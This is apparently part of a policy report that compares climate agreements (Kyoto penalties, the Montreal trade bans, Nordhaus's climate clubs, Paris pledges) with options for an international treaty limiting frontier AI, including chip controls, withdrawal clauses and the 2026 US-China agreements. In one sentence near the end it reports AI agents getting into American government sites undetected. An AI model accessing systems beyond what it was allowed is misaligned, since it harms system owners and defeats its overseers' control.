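A state could escape this debt because it negotiated its own next target. It could insist on 26 million more allowances and end up no worse off. It could also refuse any target for the next period, which would leave the committee no allowances to deduct. If it accepted a target and missed that one too, it faced no set penalty, because the parties had left the rate for later periods to a future amendment.

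The penalty's legal force was also doubtful. Kyoto's Article 18 allowed binding consequences only by amendment, which each state would have had to ratify. Saudi Arabia proposed such an amendment. The parties instead adopted the penalty by an ordinary decision and promised to consider the amendment later, but they never adopted it.

The committee never deducted any tonnes from a state's allocation. The 36 states that stayed in for the whole first period all formally complied, and several states declined a second target. The table of targets agreed in Doha, which Certifico reproduces, gives Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia targets for the first period only. The Doha amendment came into force on the last day of the second period, so for nearly eight years even the states that had accepted new targets had no binding allocation to deduct from.

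### Canada and the United States leave

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were far above that. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from Kyoto. It was the first country to do so, according to Bennett Jones' *Climate Change Developments* (2012). Kyoto required a year's notice, which Canada gave that week, and it left on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

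Kent said that leaving would save Canadians $14 billion, or $1,600 per family. That was what Canada would have spent on foreign carbon credits to cover its excess emissions, as a Globe and Mail report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011) shows. China Daily (2011) wrongly reported it as a penalty that Canada would have been legally bound to pay if it had not given notice by the end of the year. Kyoto had no fines. Canada could have stayed in, bought no credits and had the excess deducted from a second target it did not intend to accept. Leaving mainly spared it a formal finding that it had broken its promise.

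Kent also argued, in a statement published in Maclean's as *Canada out of Kyoto*, that Kyoto would not work because it did not cover the United States and China. He said the share of world emissions it covered had just fallen from less than 30 per cent to less than 13. A government that wanted to leave because of the cost would have said the same, but the figures were roughly right, and each departure strengthened the argument for the next state.

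The Paris Agreement makes states wait before they can leave. A party could not give notice during the agreement's first three years, and its exit takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017 and gave notice on the earliest possible day, in November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Rejoining under President Biden took 30 days. The three-year bar had expired by the second American exit, so the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and was out a year later.

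The waiting period delayed the first exit by more than three years but did not deter either exit. The agreement has no penalty for leaving, so the only deterrent was damage to the country's reputation. An AI treaty would be exposed to the same changes of government in Washington, and China would have to consider whether the next president would keep the current one's promise. A four-year absence from an emissions agreement does limited damage, but a year outside an AI treaty might be long enough to build the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

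### A ban on trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990, parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to them. They later extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that could show they were observing the protocol's limits were exempt. A state that left the protocol became a non-party, so the trade bans that drew states in also discouraged them from leaving.

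According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the threat of these restrictions was a significant incentive to join. Only about 15 companies made the chemicals at the time. Once their governments had joined, countries that stayed out and made no CFCs could not buy them, and those that made them had few customers abroad.

If trade penalties are added to the earlier example of ten states, they sustain the treaty only once enough states have joined. A cut still costs the state making it 3.5 and gives every state 1, but each party now also imposes trade restrictions that cost each non-party 0.5. With four parties, an outsider gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With six parties, it gets 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, so it joins, and the rest follow. Once all ten are in, each gets 6.5 and would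 get only 4.5 by leaving.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators made sure it started large by requiring at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals to ratify it before it took effect. The trade ban did little harm to the states enforcing it, because their own chemical companies were glad to lose competitors. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create the fund for developing states. With all these factors involved, it is hard to say how much the trade ban achieved alone. No state has ever withdrawn from the protocol.

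### Nordhaus's climate club

CFCs are a small part of world trade, but making almost anything a country sells emits some carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, proposed a penalty on all exports from countries that don't join a climate treaty. In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an Austrian research institute, he said that countries had dropped out of Kyoto one by one because "there were no penalties for dropping out". That exaggerates the departures, since only Canada formally withdrew, but his explanation fits Canada well.

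*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a group of states that each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or a market in allowances. Members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, but not on each other's goods. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because it is meant to make states join, and a non-member's emissions harm others whether or not they come from making exports.

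Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions with estimates of their trade, emissions and costs. He combined four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent, and looked for a membership that no group of states would want to change.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Nobody without a tariff, all 15 from about 2% |
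| $25 | 18% | Nobody without a tariff, nine at 1%, all 15 from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Nobody without a tariff, about three at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | Nobody without a tariff, about four at 9%, never all 15 |

He also started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff. Every run ended with no members, and he concluded that Kyoto was "doomed from the start".

Nordhaus calculated what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club with a carbon price of $25 if all the other rich countries had already joined. Without a tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7 billion by staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. Most of the gain from joining would come from the tariffs it charged countries still outside, but even without that income it would be $7.4 billion better off inside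 the club than outside.

The club fails at higher carbon prices because joining costs more while the penalty stays the same. A large country might price carbon at $2.50 for its own benefit when the best price for the world is $25, so joining means adding $22.50. When the best price for the world is $100, the country would choose $10 on its own, so joining means adding $90, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Many states would then rather pay the tariff. The tariff also hurts non-members less when the club has few members.

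These results assume that non-members do not retaliate, as Nordhaus states. His club would need changes to trade law that permit its tariffs and forbid retaliation, and the states it was meant to punish would have little reason to agree to them. He also warns of the danger to the trading system and offers the model as an extended example, not a proposal. IELP Blog's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) tries to avoid the legal problem with a club that concentrates its tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

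Other models suggest that a tariff of a few per cent may be far too low. The best club in Bourany (2024) has a carbon price of $100 and includes every country except Russia, but it needs a 50 per cent tariff on non-members. Iverson (2024) expects less cooperation and designs a club with two tiers. Only the United States and the European Union belong to the first tier, and other states avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of its carbon price. This club achieves a third of the ideal cut in emissions, four and a half times the cut states would make without any agreement.

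The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest existing thing to a climate club. Bourany describes it as a tariff that rises with the carbon content of imported goods. It covers a few products, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser, and is meant to prevent leakage. Importers became liable for it in January 2026, but under rules adopted in 2025 they do not start buying certificates until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how paying it will affect trade or emissions.

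The prospect of the charge may already have influenced governments. Importers can deduct a carbon price that the manufacturer has paid at home, so a government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 2025, Turkey passed a law providing for an emissions market and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium, though both had other reasons to do so. Nordhaus expected such charges to persuade few states to join, because most emissions come from things that are not traded internationally. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

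His result about high carbon prices is the most relevant to AI. A state that hopes for a decisive military or economic lead would give up far more by joining an AI treaty than by accepting a carbon price of $100, so a tariff of a few per cent would hardly affect its decision. Parties would have to withhold something the state needs for AI itself.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The obvious things to withhold from states that stay out are advanced chips, the machines that make them and cloud access to them. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling all three could make the halt MIRI proposes effective even if some states didn't join. Besides TSMC, the bottlenecks include Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the Korean and American companies that dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If China, the United States and their close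 allies belonged to the coalition, MIRI thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

The coalition would stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, and would monitor its own data centres so that non-parties could not rent chips there instead. Non-parties' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. The parties would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Non-parties could not sell AI services to the parties. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses.

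These chip controls have an advantage over Nordhaus's tariff because they hold back a state's AI development even if its government refuses to change its policy. Montreal's trade ban also gave countries a reason to join while reducing CFC use in those that stayed out, since they could not import the chemicals.

MIRI lists many things non-parties could still do. The most dangerous is to build superintelligence themselves, and MIRI concedes that a single reckless project could cancel out every party's caution. A non-party could also host secret work for a party or attract researchers from abroad. Only a few people can advance frontier AI, so recruiting even a handful of them would help a non-party a great deal. If a non-party seemed close to building superintelligence, parties that doubted anyone could stop it might abandon the treaty and race too.

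Other items on the list are slower and more political. The coalition has to watch every non-party, which is hardest when it is new and has few members to share the work. AI companies outside the treaty would have lower costs, so companies inside would lobby their governments to leave or never to join. Kent's complaint about the United States and China suggests that governments would be receptive to such lobbying.

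Non-parties could also keep improving chips and training methods so that they would need fewer chips. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way, which looks optimistic given the earlier figures. At present, 1,000 H100s would need about 33 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then after a little more than four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in four months. Progress would probably be slower, since the threefold rate reflects the work of the whole field, most of which would have stopped. But even without any improvement, the same 1,000 chips could exceed the draft's limit in 12 days, so the coalition would have to keep holdouts from getting even modest numbers of chips.

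China is the member the coalition most needs, because it is building its own version of every step in the supply chain. If China stayed out, the other members could slow its AI development but not stop it.

### American controls on chips and remote access

The United States already withholds chips from China, outside any treaty. Until recently, Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this. BIS (2026) says it wants the rules on remote access to match those on shipping the chips.

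The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to sell the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the American government fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the requirement for those five countries.

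Controls like these could help a treaty by giving the American government practice in tracking chips and rented computing power, which a coalition would have to do on a larger scale. But a penalty persuades a state to join only if joining ends it. Montreal's trade ban stopped applying to a state once it joined, or if it observed the limits without joining. The American rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so China cannot get the chips by agreeing to restrain its AI developers.

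The American government has a different aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said that American AI companies' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard that would conclude that the controls exist to keep China behind, and would doubt any promise to lift them if China showed restraint.

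The controls also become less useful for bargaining the longer they last. Bessent said that China could still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years from succeeding, but a country will concede less to have the controls lifted as it becomes less dependent on imported chips. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with the United States.

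The controls would work as an inducement only if the United States said what a state must do to escape them and applied that rule to friends and rivals alike. Indonesia or Brazil could qualify by registering its data centres and admitting inspectors. China could qualify by accepting the same limits as the United States, with new chips going only to monitored sites. American officials would have to value Chinese restraint more than the American lead, and Bessent's remarks suggest they do not.

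### Ending or relaxing an AI agreement

States may be more willing to join a treaty if they know how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys eight earlier agreements (counting the Montreal Protocol and its parent convention as one) and finds that none defines when its purpose has been achieved and it can lapse. They mostly specify how a single state can leave.

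| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | States that have given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after a term of about 14 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
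| START, on strategic nuclear weapons (1991) | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty requires three.) Most of the arms treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, though the state judges whether they have. An exit clause does not prevent disputes. Many states do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START, without formally leaving.

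Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps training compute, and asks what conditions should allow the parties to raise it. A good condition would be accurate, meaning it is met only when the danger has fallen. It would also be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and have a precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last.

No condition for ending the cap meets every criterion. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but its arrival gives no information about the danger, and developers could spend the final years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents might only show that the cap was working, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate condition, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

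Finke therefore recommends postponing that decision while keeping the limits in force. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to studying the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set limits. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted while experts deliberate. But this arrangement favours the states least worried about AI, since a state that wanted the limits to end would only have to keep disagreeing.

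A party could also leave early, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a non-party far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four. Four months' notice would leave parties free to train larger models by the time the newcomer was ready, whereas a year's notice could give the newcomer an eight-month start. Four months is also shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared in 2010.

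The scenario requires a cap so high that only a frontier data centre can reach it. Under MIRI's draft, 1,000 H100s are enough to reach the cap, and a state could install those in an existing building in much less than four months. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period should then be even shorter. There should be no notice period if the parties could keep chips away from non-parties. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

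A short notice period also helps a party that wants to leave in order to race. It would already have its data centres, and the others would have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. MIRI's rule is meant to prevent this by requiring a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters. The parties could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. That would close the loophole Canada used to leave Kyoto, but the United States and China would have the most to dismantle, and neither is likely to agree to give up the means to resume its own programme.

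### A holdout that no penalty moves

Some governments will accept almost any economic loss for a weapon they think they need. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Its case is better evidence that sanctions can fail, although MIRI cites it as an example of how the world can deal with such a state.

MIRI's draft sets out "protective actions" against any state, party or not, that is credibly moving towards superintelligence. They start with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and end with seizing or disabling the hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if a state is determined to press ahead, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required", and that preventing human extinction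 would justify even a war.

They expect this to be rare. They argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and that even one that put the risk at only 5 per cent would hesitate to defy an alliance of great powers that had announced what it would do. The announcement matters because a holdout that misjudged the parties' resolve could start a war that neither side wanted. A treaty could help by stating in advance what would trigger an attack, which a single state threatening sabotage might leave unclear.

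They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a state will use force to delay a weapons programme, but it did not enforce a treaty. Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not authorise its members to attack one another, and the United States acted without the UN Security Council's approval. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and an AI treaty could not change that for a state that had never joined it. The Council could authorise an attack if all five permanent members were parties to the treaty, but a permanent member that had stayed out could veto the resolution.

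Whether the parties would carry out the threat depends on whom they would be fighting. In the earlier two-state example, a catastrophe cost each state 20. Suppose that attacking would remove the danger, and that a war would cost the parties 1 each against a weak holdout and 15 each against a nuclear power. They would then gain by attacking the weak state if they put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent, and the nuclear power if they put it above 75 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain, so for them the threat is credible against anyone. A government that estimated the risk at 20 per cent would attack the weak state but let the nuclear power continue, and the nuclear power would know that the threat against it was not credible.

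Force also works only if the parties can find the target. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and bomb, but satellites would not reveal a cluster of 100, and a group of researchers working on better training methods could be anywhere. Threatening large sites gives a determined holdout a reason to disperse its chips, which would slow its training but make the next strike harder. The parties could also be wrong about what a site was doing, so an attack might kill people at a data centre that served hospitals and leave the actual project untouched.

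## Voluntary pledges, summits and scientific panels

Penalties strong enough to change a major power's behavior are hard to agree on and can be dangerous to impose. Climate negotiators gave up on them in 2015, when the Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's negotiated targets with pledge and review. The AI agreements of late 2026 also rely on promises without penalties, so Paris provides a decade of evidence on what such promises achieve.

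### How Paris works

Each party starts by writing a pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", and chooses both the target and how to measure it. Britain has promised to cut emissions to 81 per cent below their 1990 level by 2035. China has promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from whatever peak they reach. India's pledge for 2030 limits emissions per unit of economic output, so its total emissions can keep rising. No other government has to approve a pledge, and it is hard to say which of these three is the most demanding for the country that made it.

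Parties then report on their emissions and progress every two years, starting in 2024, although the poorest states and small islands may report when they choose. Experts review the reports, and other governments can question the state concerned. A committee can take up a party's failure to file a pledge or report, but it cannot rule on whether a pledge was adequate or was kept.

Every five years governments also assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which is supposed to inform the next pledges. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to triple renewable power capacity by 2030 and move away from fossil fuels, without singling out any country. The next pledges, for the years to 2035, were due in February 2025, and most governments missed the deadline. By the end of September only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch's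 *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. A year later about two-thirds of countries had done so.

### What the pledges have delivered

UNEP compares the pledges with the Paris goals every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The October 2026 edition projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep their pledges in full and 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put the figure for the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. The American exit explains about 0.1°C of the increase. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures, 2.6°C for the 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C for current policies, and finds that progress has stalled for five years.

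On either estimate, keeping the pledges would lower warming by only 0.1 to 0.2°C compared with current policies. Many countries are behind on their 2030 targets, but most of the gap to the Paris goals exists because the pledges are too weak. We would expect this when governments set their own targets and risk only embarrassment by missing them, since the safe course is to promise roughly what they were going to do anyway.

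The pledges would cut the world's emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do, and returning to that level by 2100 requires a cut of 45 per cent. Even staying below 2°C requires 24 per cent. According to UNEP's own summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions under the pledges would exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes in 2035 and the 2°C path by 6 billion. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

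UNEP measured the gap of 16 billion tonnes against a new path to 1.5°C. Its previous path, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, would have given a gap of 25 billion tonnes. The parties to an AI agreement that measured progress against a safety goal would face the same temptation to relax the goal after everyone had missed it.

Emissions have grown more slowly since 2015, rising by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade compared with 1.7 per cent before that, and UNEP's summary cites evidence that climate policies work. Over the same decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Falling prices drove much of that growth and made it cheaper for states to keep their pledges. In AI, commercial pressure makes pledges harder to keep, since each improvement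 makes the next model more valuable to whoever builds it.

### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, wants an AI agreement that combines features of the Paris Agreement and nuclear arms control. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), she praises the climate agreement for its broad membership and regular updates, but says that states that distrust one another also need testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would define frontier models and set thresholds for closer scrutiny. It would also require incident reports, protect model weights from theft and send independent testers to examine the most dangerous systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored a commitment.

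Paris has no such bodies, so the proposal is closer to the audit treaty of Scholefield and colleagues than its name suggests. It does take the practice of revision from Paris, which an AI agreement would certainly need.

Pledges can also avoid the need for Senate approval, an advantage Palacio does not mention. President Obama could join the Paris Agreement without that approval partly because its targets were not legally binding. After the Byrd-Hagel vote, that may have been the only way to bring the United States in. Joining this way also meant that the next president could withdraw without asking the Senate.

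The usual objection to pledge and review is that it is too slow. Five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP's summary. A wasted round of climate pledges therefore does limited and fairly predictable damage, and governments can try again. AI develops much faster. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a compute limit set at one stocktake would, by the next one five years later, allow a model that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, they will arrive before the second round of pledges.

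Governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, thinks they have no time to repeat that process for AI. He concedes that it could be argued the slow pace suits climate change, which is a slow-moving harm. For AI, he wants governments to draft binding agreements now, while experts still disagree about the risks, so that a text is ready if the danger becomes obvious.

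Pledges do not require a five-year cycle, however. Under the Paris Agreement, 194 parties have to report, and many have few officials to write the reports. An AI agreement would mainly concern two states and perhaps a dozen companies, which could report on their use of compute every three months. A faster cycle would address much of Perlo's complaint.

It would not make the promises more believable. In the earlier two-state example with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state that intends to race gets 0 if its rival holds back and −2.4 if its rival races too, so it will promise restraint to get its rival to hold back. A state that intends to hold back will make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. An AI pledge is informative only if somebody can check it, and the hard part is then the checking described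 earlier, with its inspectors and chip registers.

Embarrassment is also likely to work less well for AI than for emissions. The Harvard International Review notes that governments may hesitate to criticise others for missing their climate pledges, for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. Most states have no frontier AI developers and so no failures of their own to hide, but they have a different reason to avoid criticising others, because they depend on American or Chinese models and chips.

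### The AI summits

Governments have already tried something like pledge and review for AI companies. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company set its own level, much as each state sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and no outside body is responsible for judging whether the level is low enough.

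The summits then moved away from safety. Perlo describes the third, in Paris in February 2025, as notable for its discord. Its topics ranged from the energy use of data centres to AI tools for less widely spoken languages, the mood was against regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a weak declaration. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

Climate conferences can be just as disappointing as AI summits, but the countries attending them are parties to a convention and resume negotiations from the text the last conference left. The AI summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each host has largely chosen its own agenda.

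### A broad convention with protocols added later

A framework convention would provide that missing base. This type of treaty sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols, which each state can join or refuse. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares this with a separate treaty for each AI problem and concludes that a framework convention may be the most workable option. It favours a hybrid that has a wide scope and includes, from the start, specific obligations on the issues where states already agree.

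Both Kyoto and Montreal came about this way, but at very different speeds. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol was in force less than four years later. They adopted the climate convention in May 1992, and Kyoto took effect almost 13 years later. When British scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole two months after the Vienna Convention, governments already had a treaty to build on, and the chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. Perlo's advice to have a draft ready fits the ozone case. The climate case shows that a useful protocol can also come long after the framework, and that a state can join the framework but refuse the protocol, as the United States did.

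The voting rules matter at least as much as the order of the treaties. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, provided that most developed and most developing states are in favour. The new limit then binds every party after about six months, without further ratification. Kyoto's parties had to ratify their second round of targets one by one, which took eight years. An AI protocol with a compute limit would need Montreal's rule or a faster one. Because such a rule would let other states outvote them, the United States and China would probably accept it only if each kept a veto.

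The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. The Harvard International Review reports that critics object to its exceptions for private and military activities, which together cover nearly all frontier development. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but the Senate has not approved it.

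Villalobos and Maas's hybrid would need a subject that rival states already agree on, and by late 2026 incident reporting looked like the best candidate. It places little burden on a state and does not slow its AI work. A limit on training would have to wait for a protocol, and states would resist it there as much as they would in a separate treaty.

### Scientific panels

Experts who want a scientific body for AI usually model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988, four years before the climate convention. AI now has two rough equivalents. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

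| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Scientists whom governments have elected, from names put forward by governments and observer organisations | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | No | No, but an advisory panel nominated by about 30 governments comments on it |
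| Time between reports | Five to nine years for a full assessment | One year | About one year |

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which slows the IPCC's work and lets them remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing how much different groups of countries had contributed to the growth in emissions. But a government that has approved a summary can hardly dispute it at the next negotiation. The first IPCC assessment, in 1990, helped lead to the climate convention, and the second, in 1995, helped lead to the Kyoto Protocol.

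The AI reports go without that commitment so that they can be published quickly. This seems the right choice, because an AI assessment that took seven years would describe systems no longer in use. Even climate scientists have trouble with the delay. In 2026, UNEP had to abandon the IPCC's latest scenarios because they assumed emissions cuts that had never happened.

A panel could narrow the gap between two governments' estimates of the danger. In the two-state example, such a gap was enough to start a race. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the UN panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. So far the evidence has not settled much. The first Safety Report, by 96 experts, recorded that some of them expected society-wide harm within a few years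 and others thought it was decades away, as Perlo notes.

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but scientists who assess AI depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about their models. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can say little about the danger of war between states. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, so even if the Chinese government accepted the panel's findings, it would have no assurance that the United States did.

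### The agreements of late 2026

Governments and companies announced more AI agreements between September and November 2026 than in the previous two years, but none of them limits what anyone may build.

| Agreement | Who agreed | What they promised | What is missing | Closest climate arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, 26 September | United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for warnings | A definition of an incident | The two countries' climate working group of 2013 |
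| White House accord, 29 September | American technology companies | To follow a code of conduct on AI safety | Legal force and foreign developers | European carmakers' promise of 1998 |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | The United States, China, deadlines and risk limits | The Global Methane Pledge of 2021 |
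| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions | Definitions and checks | The general aim of the 1992 convention |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Nobody yet | A UN framework within a year | A mandate to negotiate | The UN resolution of 1990 that opened climate talks |

The most important dialogue is between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which agreed to restart AI safety talks in Beijing in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks for what they would reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say little.

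Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The presidents approved a channel of this kind in Washington the following week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The White House uses this term simply as Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue does not commit either side to discussing superintelligence as MIRI or Katzke and Futerman use the word.

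Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither side has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

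Nuclear safety offers a better model for the channel. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention that sets out when a state must warn others and what the warning must include. A state must give warning when a radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety there, and must report details including the time, place and likely cause. An AI version would need a similar trigger, such as an agent operating on computers in another country without permission. Developers would also need to notice such incidents, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents got into American government sites.

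The dialogue has a closer precedent in climate diplomacy. The United States and China set up a climate working group in 2013, and about 19 months later, in November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced emissions targets that helped make the Paris Agreement possible. Neither president thought his country needed higher emissions than the other to be secure.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session of the AI dialogue took place during trade talks in September. The next was due in November. Although the sessions were arranged quickly, neither government appears to have published any result. Holding AI talks alongside trade talks gives both sides more to bargain with, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could disrupt the incident channel.

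At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The public account comes largely from Bessent, whom AsiaOne quotes as saying both that humans are involved in "any military decisions" and that AI may not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The climate convention's promise to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate was just as vague, and governments took 18 years to turn it into a temperature, the 2°C limit they adopted in Cancún in 2010. The understanding addresses a real route to war, and a state gives up little by accepting it, which is probably why the two leaders could agree.

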